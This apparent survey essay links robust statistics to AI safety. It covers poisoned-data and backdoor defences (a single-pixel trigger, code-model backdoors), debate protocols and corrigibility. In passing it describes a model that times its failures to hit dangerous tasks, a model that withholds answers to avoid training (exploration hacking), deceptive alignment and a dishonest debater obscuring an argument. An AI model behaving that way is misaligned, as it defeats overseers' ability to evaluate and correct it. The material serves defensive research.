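*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* tested the filter on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting these people along the two directions of largest variance in the data roughly reproduces a map of Europe. When the researchers added false points to a version of the data with 20 coordinates per person, the map became unrecognisable. The filter mostly restored the map, judging by eye, while simple pruning did not.

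It also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset included only four people from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. Removing them may be acceptable in a study of Western Europe, but a study of the whole continent would lose some of the people it was meant to describe.

The researchers also had to adapt the algorithm, because a direct implementation with the cautious thresholds from the theory removed no points in many realistic cases. They adjusted the threshold until the filter removed roughly the expected share of false points. This requires a good estimate of that share.

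### Finding poisoned training examples

Some attackers poison training data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular trigger. In one example from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the attacker puts a single grey pixel in pictures of planes, labels them as birds and adds them to the training data. The trained classifier then labels planes as birds when the pictures contain that pixel.

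The pixel changes a picture too little for the filter's variance test to detect. But the trained network relies heavily on the pixel to predict the label "bird", so the poisoned pictures stand out in the network's later layers. Tran and colleagues run a simple filter once on the numbers that one of these layers produces for every picture labelled "bird", then retrain the network.

Tests of this method used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, and added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In nine of the 16 main tests, a single pass removed every poisoned picture. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than on a network trained only on clean data. The method also worked on a class that combined cats and dogs to make the clean data more varied.

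Their lemma assumes that the clean and poisoned groups each have variance at most σ² in every direction and that the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. A cut-off along the direction of largest variance then misplaces less than a fraction ε of each group. The published measurements don't meet the distance condition. When 500 of the 5,500 pictures labelled "bird" were poisoned, the two means were about 68 apart, but the lemma requires at least 137. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the best constant.

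More recent results are less encouraging. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) applied the same defence to models that process computer code. It used three kinds of trigger and poisoned 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training data. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

They tried 28 settings of the defence, varying, for example, how many directions it examines. In two thirds of the cases, another setting did better than the usual ones. With one type of trigger and 5 per cent poisoned data, the attack succeeded every time under the usual settings, but only 4.3 per cent of the time under the best ones. No single setting was best for all attacks, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure directly which setting works. The main experiments used CodeBERT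 and CodeT5, which are small by current standards, because running all the tests on a newer model would have taken too much computation.

Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples a defence removes is a poor guide to whether the attack still works. This is probably partly because an attack needs so few of them. If 10 per cent of the data are poisoned and a defence removes nine tenths of the poisoned examples, about 1 per cent of the data are still poisoned, which was enough for every attack in their tests. A theorem that bounds the error in a mean is therefore of limited use against backdoors, because the attacker doesn't need to move the mean far.

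*GradSentry* (2026) presents a method for filtering poisoned examples out of the data used to fine-tune language models. It notes that earlier filters compare each example with the others, so they depend on the amount of data and on how densely the examples are packed, especially when poisoned examples are rare. GradSentry instead scores each example by its own gradient and removes those whose gradients are spread unusually evenly over several directions. It therefore doesn't need a large, dense dataset, but it assumes that poisoned examples have such gradients.

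Sometimes the defender has no training data to filter. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who receives only the finished model and must recover the trigger. Theorems about corrupted samples don't apply, because the auditor has no samples. The benchmark provides a set of poisoned models and evaluates four methods of eliciting their hidden behaviour. Side effects, such as unusual results on truthfulness tests, revealed that some of the models were poisoned.

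### Separation and dimension

If pictures from different classes are far apart, a robust classifier exists. Suppose any two pictures from different classes differ by at least 2r in some colour value. Then a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training picture still labels a training picture correctly after its colour values each change by less than r.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between pictures from different classes in several image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest training pictures from different classes differ by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 of the 255 steps. The nearest-picture rule would therefore withstand changes of almost 27 steps to the training pictures, while researchers usually test changes of up to 8.

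This is evidence against the explanation that adversarial examples exist because robust classifiers don't. It doesn't show how to learn a good robust classifier, since a new picture often has a different label from the nearest training picture. In the 2026 verification competition, the best reported certified accuracy was only 35.5 per cent for changes of up to 8 steps.

Images also seem to vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a small distance r of a given point grows like r^m, so we can estimate m, the intrinsic dimension, from the distances between neighbours. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this approach to estimate a dimension of 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures have about 150,000 values each. Tulchinskii and colleagues (2023)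 found an intrinsic dimension of about 9 for the embeddings of the words and word fragments within a typical human-written text.

These estimates are rough because ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training pictures, while doubling the distance on a 40-dimensional surface multiplies the number of neighbours by about 10^12. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee the low effective rank that Oliveira and colleagues use in their bounds for robust means. A surface of few dimensions can bend through hundreds of directions, giving the data substantial variance in all of them.

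### From structure to guarantees

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region of extremely small volume. This is because the robust part of a class must lie some distance from the class's boundary, and in high dimensions most of a region's volume is near its boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, shrinking a ball's radius by 1 per cent leaves about 4 × 10^−14 of its volume.

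Conversely, a robust classifier exists if each class is concentrated on a small region and these regions are far enough apart. For data near several low-dimensional flat sets, Pal and colleagues construct a classifier whose certificates take the shape of the data into account. A change perpendicular to all the flat sets carries no information about the class, so the classifier can ignore it even if it is large. Real images lie on curved surfaces at best, so the result applies to them only where a flat set is a good local approximation.

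*Smoothed Analysis for Learning Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) assumes another kind of structure, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input, though the learner doesn't know which. The inputs must have light tails but can otherwise have any distribution. The target is also easier than in agnostic learning, because the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best classifier would on inputs with a little Gaussian noise added.

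The noise rules out the hard cases. Averaging a classifier's output over the noise turns the jump at its boundary into a slope, which a low-degree polynomial can approximate even when the inputs are not normally distributed. Classifiers that rely on very narrow stripes, like those in the lower bounds for Massart noise, do badly once the noise blurs the stripes, so the learner doesn't have to match them. For example, the method can learn a region bounded by k halfspaces when few inputs lie close to its boundary. Earlier algorithms took time exponential in k, but the new one doesn't if the margin and the desired accuracy are fixed.

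The measurements of image dimension don't show that this theorem applies to images, because they measure the dimension of the surface on which the pictures lie, not the number of directions that determine the label. Pictures could vary in only 40 ways and still have labels that depend on thousands of directions in pixel space.

### Properties that a sample cannot confirm

No finite sample can establish that a distribution has light tails. Suppose a quantity usually has variance 1 but takes the value 100,000 once in a million draws. A sample of 10,000 draws has a 99 per cent chance of missing this value, and the sample will then show no sign of a heavy tail. Yet the rare value raises the true variance to about 10,000 and shifts the true mean by 0.1.

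The importance of events too rare to appear in a sample depends on what the theorem guarantees. If an event never occurs in 10,000 independent draws, its probability is very likely below 0.03 per cent, so it can add at most that much to a classifier's error rate on similar data. But the same event can shift a mean by any amount if its value is extreme enough.

Many theorems also don't require a full description of the distribution. The main theorem in *Sever* requires only that the clean sample's average gradients be close to the true ones. Similarly, the testable learners for halfspaces check only a limited set of moments.

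Diakonikolas and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that models such as the normal distribution are not meant to be exactly true, and their definition of corruption allows for some misfit. If the real distribution is within total variation distance ε of a normal one, its samples are equivalent to normal samples after an adversary has replaced about a fraction ε of them. A theorem for corrupted normal data therefore also covers data that are approximately normal.

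This helps less in high dimensions, where rare errors in each coordinate can together affect most of the rows. Suppose 1 per cent of the entries in each of 400 columns are missing, and the software records them as 999. If the gaps are independent, about 98 per cent of the rows contain at least one, so nearly every data point counts as corrupted.

An adversary can also exploit the places where an assumption fails. In the earlier example, false points at distance 20 made up 5 per cent of the data and raised the variance in their direction from 1 to about 20, which made them easy to find. If the clean variance in that direction is 100, the same points raise it only to about 114. They still move the mean by 1, but a user who doesn't know the clean variance to within 14 per cent cannot tell that anything is wrong. Real data often have a few directions like this, and an attacker with access to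 similar data can find them as easily as the defender can.

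## What do these results imply for guarantees about AI behaviour?

Most guarantees for learning algorithms bound an average, such as the share of inputs a classifier gets wrong. An average is a poor measure of safety if a few failures could cause most of the harm.

An AI system that fails on one task in a million will fail about 1,000 times in a billion tasks. Suppose 1,000 of the billion tasks are dangerous, such as changing the controls of a power grid. If the failures occur at random, the chance that any of them affects a dangerous task is only about 0.1 per cent. But a system that failed on every dangerous task and no others would have the same failure rate. A trial on 100,000 random tasks would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, whichever of the two systems was tested.

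A capable system might be able to recognise the dangerous tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute raises this problem in its alignment research agenda. Learning theory usually treats the failures that a guarantee permits as random, but the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls when they happen.

### Guarantees that assume enough resources

UK AISI's agenda aims for what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a stated property, such as honesty, if the process has enough resources, including training time, network capacity and good data from people. UK AISI thinks experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence on their own, and full formal verification may be too hard.

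The proofs typically describe an equilibrium, where neither side of a training game could gain by changing its strategy. Real training may never reach one. For example, a model might withhold its best answers so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI therefore wants separate evidence that training converges, and it considers the field far from able to base a safety argument on asymptotic guarantees.

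Even a successful proof would usually guarantee the property in only a fraction 1 − ε of cases. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists open problems, including how to restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases. Continued training after release can keep the average error low as the tasks change, but it cannot rule out a single disastrous error. Another idea is to use only the average of many outputs, so that no single output has much influence. That could work for a forecast, but not for commands to a computer, because different commands have no useful average.

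### Detecting a hidden trigger

A model that fails only on chosen occasions resembles one with a backdoor and a hidden trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can detect the trigger, even if the attacker may rewrite the model in any way instead of just poisoning its training data. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
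2. Chance selects the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's full code and examines an input as it arrives. Inspecting the model alone would not be enough, because cryptography can hide a backdoor.

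Defence can be impossible if the attacker knows the trigger before choosing f. For example, if each function in the class outputs 1 for a single input and 0 for all others, the attacker could choose f to output 1 at the trigger and f* to output 1 at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 at one input, along with an unrelated input where it outputs 0.

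If the trigger is random and computing time is unlimited, the defender can learn normal behaviour from the suspect function itself. The defender runs the function on random inputs, uses the results to predict its output at the input in question, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs on which f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. For halfspaces with 400 yes-or-no features and ε of one in a million, the defender is right more than 99 per cent of the time with samples of about 200,000 inputs.

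Reliable detection generally requires ε, the fraction of inputs that the trigger affects, to be well below 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. Rarer triggers are easier to detect because the attacker must choose a more unusual function to create them. A class of large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the billions, in which case the guarantee covers only triggers that affect fewer than one input in billions.

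The intractable step is learning. Christiano and colleagues show that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, a defender can efficiently detect triggers hidden in those functions. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if the class contains all polynomial-size logical circuits. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, changes its output at the trigger and scrambles the code. Without the secret key, the defender cannot tell that the new output is wrong, because the correct output looks random.

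Some classes allow detection without learning. A decision tree checks one feature of the input at a time, and if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the checks. A tree with 1,000 endpoints makes 20 or more checks on at most 0.1 per cent of inputs. Suppose f and f* are two such trees that differ on at most one input in 2^40 (about a trillion). Together they must make at least 40 checks on the trigger, because with fewer checks they would differ on more inputs. The original tree almost certainly makes fewer than 20, so the altered tree makes more than 20.

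Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They see the random trigger as the flaw in the analogy, because a deceptive model need not misbehave on random occasions. They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how a model arrives at its output, such as counting questions in a tree, but they have few examples.

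They are less worried about the impossibility result. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce code as scrambled as the code in their proof, though it could still produce networks that are hard to interpret. Developers also have the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to reveal the trigger. In the cryptographic construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger.

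### Judging arguments that are too long to check

In AI safety via debate, one AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a human judges the result. The debaters break a complex claim into subclaims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a point simple enough for the human to decide.

A dishonest debater can exploit this process. Suppose the debate is about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither can find it, because that would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient method for doing so. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments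 problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids the intractable step by giving the second debater an easier task. The first debater, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims, but the second, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then selects a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The prover's reward grows with the size of the error it identifies. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably select a true one, where the estimate is off by only one percentage point, so it gets almost no reward.

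A dishonest estimator could use the same answer against a correct argument. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. The estimator could insist that exactly one is false, without saying which. It could then assign each subclaim a 99 per cent chance of being true while assigning the conclusion a zero per cent chance.

The protocol therefore assumes that a correct prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. When all 100 subclaims are necessary, ρ is 100. Suppose instead that the conclusion depends on what most of 99 studies found, and 66 support it. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies support the conclusion,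 one error is enough to overturn the majority, so ρ is 50.

If the only available arguments are unstable, a correct prover may lose, but the estimator can still defeat false claims on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail. They argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. For mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, they suggest machine checking instead.

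The stability assumption must hold far more reliably than the conclusion it supports. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem can guarantee correct answers to more than 95 per cent of questions only if stability fails on at most about two questions in a million. The prover must also be able to answer all the subclaims about as reliably.

The proof shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists. Constructing it requires the correct answers and takes exponential time, so developers would depend on training to find a similar strategy. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time construction. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For q = 10, this factor is about a billion.

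The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. A revision dated July 2026 corrects the definition by separately limiting how much the probability of each subclaim can change.

### Checking stability during the debate

Four of the same researchers have since designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater states which subclaims are true. If the second debater then shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

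Suppose the first debater says that 66 of the 99 studies support the conclusion, when no more than 49 do. At least 17 of the 66 claims are false, so a random pick finds a false one at least about 26 per cent of the time. If each false claim rests on another 99 subclaims of the same kind, the chance of following the error through five levels is at least one in 900. About 5,000 debates would therefore almost certainly expose the error, even though the full argument has about 9.5 billion subclaims at the lowest level.

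The debaters now check stability during the debate, much as a testable learner checks its data. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound for protocols that can obtain human judgements but have no information about how people make them. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgements to find an error through d levels of subclaims, so the large number of judgements that unstable arguments require is not specific to one protocol. Their preprint is from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

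Both protocols treat the human's final judgement as correct. Suppose people are wrong about one question in 10,000, and a debater can search through 100,000 possible subclaims. It may find about ten that people would judge wrongly, and training that rewards winning would also reward finding them. UK AISI suggests assuming that people are wrong about an unknown fraction ε of questions. The protocol should then report uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction of questions could reverse the result. This resembles ε-corruption, with human judgements in place of data points.

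Correlated evidence is another difficulty. If each of the 66 supporting studies independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 17 or more are wrong is about 1 in 5,000. If all 66 rely on the same dataset, which has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, the conclusion also has a 10 per cent chance of losing its support. Stability allows for such correlations, but it gives a weak bound of about 40 per cent in this example. UK AISI warns that an AI system could offer many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from the same source.

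UK AISI proposes to test whether people's real arguments are stable by making small changes to the outputs of people and AI systems in a debate and measuring the effect on the result. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that gave some evidence that debate helps limited language models judge the output of others. Those experiments came before both protocols, so they did not test either one.

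### Proofs about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. Their framework has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a formal statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system satisfies this statement within the model. Nobody can work through every consequence of an action in the real world, so the proof assumes that the model is accurate enough.

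The proofs about small control systems in the 2026 verification competition have the same form. A realistic model of a society or an economy would be far harder to write down and verify. Even in a narrow field, a model can omit something that matters. A proof that a machine never gives a patient too much of a drug might assume that the body clears the drug at a normal rate, which would be false for someone with kidney disease. A cautious model can allow for a range of rates, but the proof applies only if the patient's true rate lies within that range.

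Optimisation can make the problem worse. Suppose a planner compares a million plans using a model that is wrong about only a few of them. If the errors make those plans look unusually good, the planner will tend to choose one of them.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

In 2025, Aran Nayebi gave a lower bound on how much communication alignment requires. He considers N agents, human or artificial, who must reach nearly the same expectations about M objectives. Even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing time, in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, where ε is the disagreement they tolerate.

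Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the resources required also grow in proportion to D, the number of situations that the objectives distinguish. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion situations. For agents that have limited computing power and learn by sampling, the resources required can grow exponentially with D when rare situations matter.

Nayebi concludes that developers should choose a small set of objectives and concentrate on the situations where safety matters most. His main candidate is corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown by people. His version has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Success at the task can never compensate for failure on an earlier objective. He proves that the probability of failure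 grows only in proportion to the errors in learning these objectives and in planning. Developers would still have to keep those errors small in dangerous situations, which may be rare in the training data.

His lower bounds are worst-case results, like the hardness results for learning halfspaces from arbitrary inputs. If people's objectives overlap, so that agreement on one brings agreement on others, much less communication might be enough. The bounds still rule out an efficient method that works for every possible set of objectives.

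| Proposal | Guarantee | Intractable step | Assumption that avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger detection (Christiano and colleagues) | The defender recognises a trigger with high probability | Learning the model's normal behaviour | The trigger is random and the class is efficiently learnable |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Answers are correct on most questions, at equilibrium | Finding the false subclaim | A correct prover has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims |
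| Debate with a sensitivity check (Li and colleagues) | An honest debater wins on each question, with high probability | Searching the whole argument | A correct prover has a stable argument |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Effects are acceptable within a world model | Working through all real consequences | The world model is accurate enough |
| Corrigibility (Nayebi) | The probability of failure is bounded | Agreeing on every objective in every situation | A few objectives in strict order are enough |

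### Where the comparison with robust statistics fails

As in robust statistics, an assumption makes each of these guarantees feasible. But theorems about corrupted data can refer to the clean data, while AI behaviour has no clean version to refer to. People disagree about the right response to many requests, and the requests change as people find new uses for a system.

There is also no agreed perturbation set for behaviour. A small change to an AI system's request is even harder to define than a small change to a single sentence, because the request can also change in language, length or accompanying documents. Some large changes should not affect the response, while adding the word "not" may reverse it.

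An ε-corruption adversary can choose the most damaging points, but the theorem covers every choice within a fixed limit. The optimisation process in AI training is a different kind of adversary, because it can push the model towards cases where an assumption fails. If a reward is wrong in a few rare situations, further training may teach the model to bring those situations about. An assumption that held for an early version of a model may therefore fail for a later one.

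In robust mean estimation, any large shift in the mean shows up in the variance. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between the harm a rare action could do and any measurable change in a model's ordinary behaviour. A single command could cause great damage while leaving every average almost unchanged. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether assumptions about an adversary's power could at least limit the largest harm a system's mistakes might cause.
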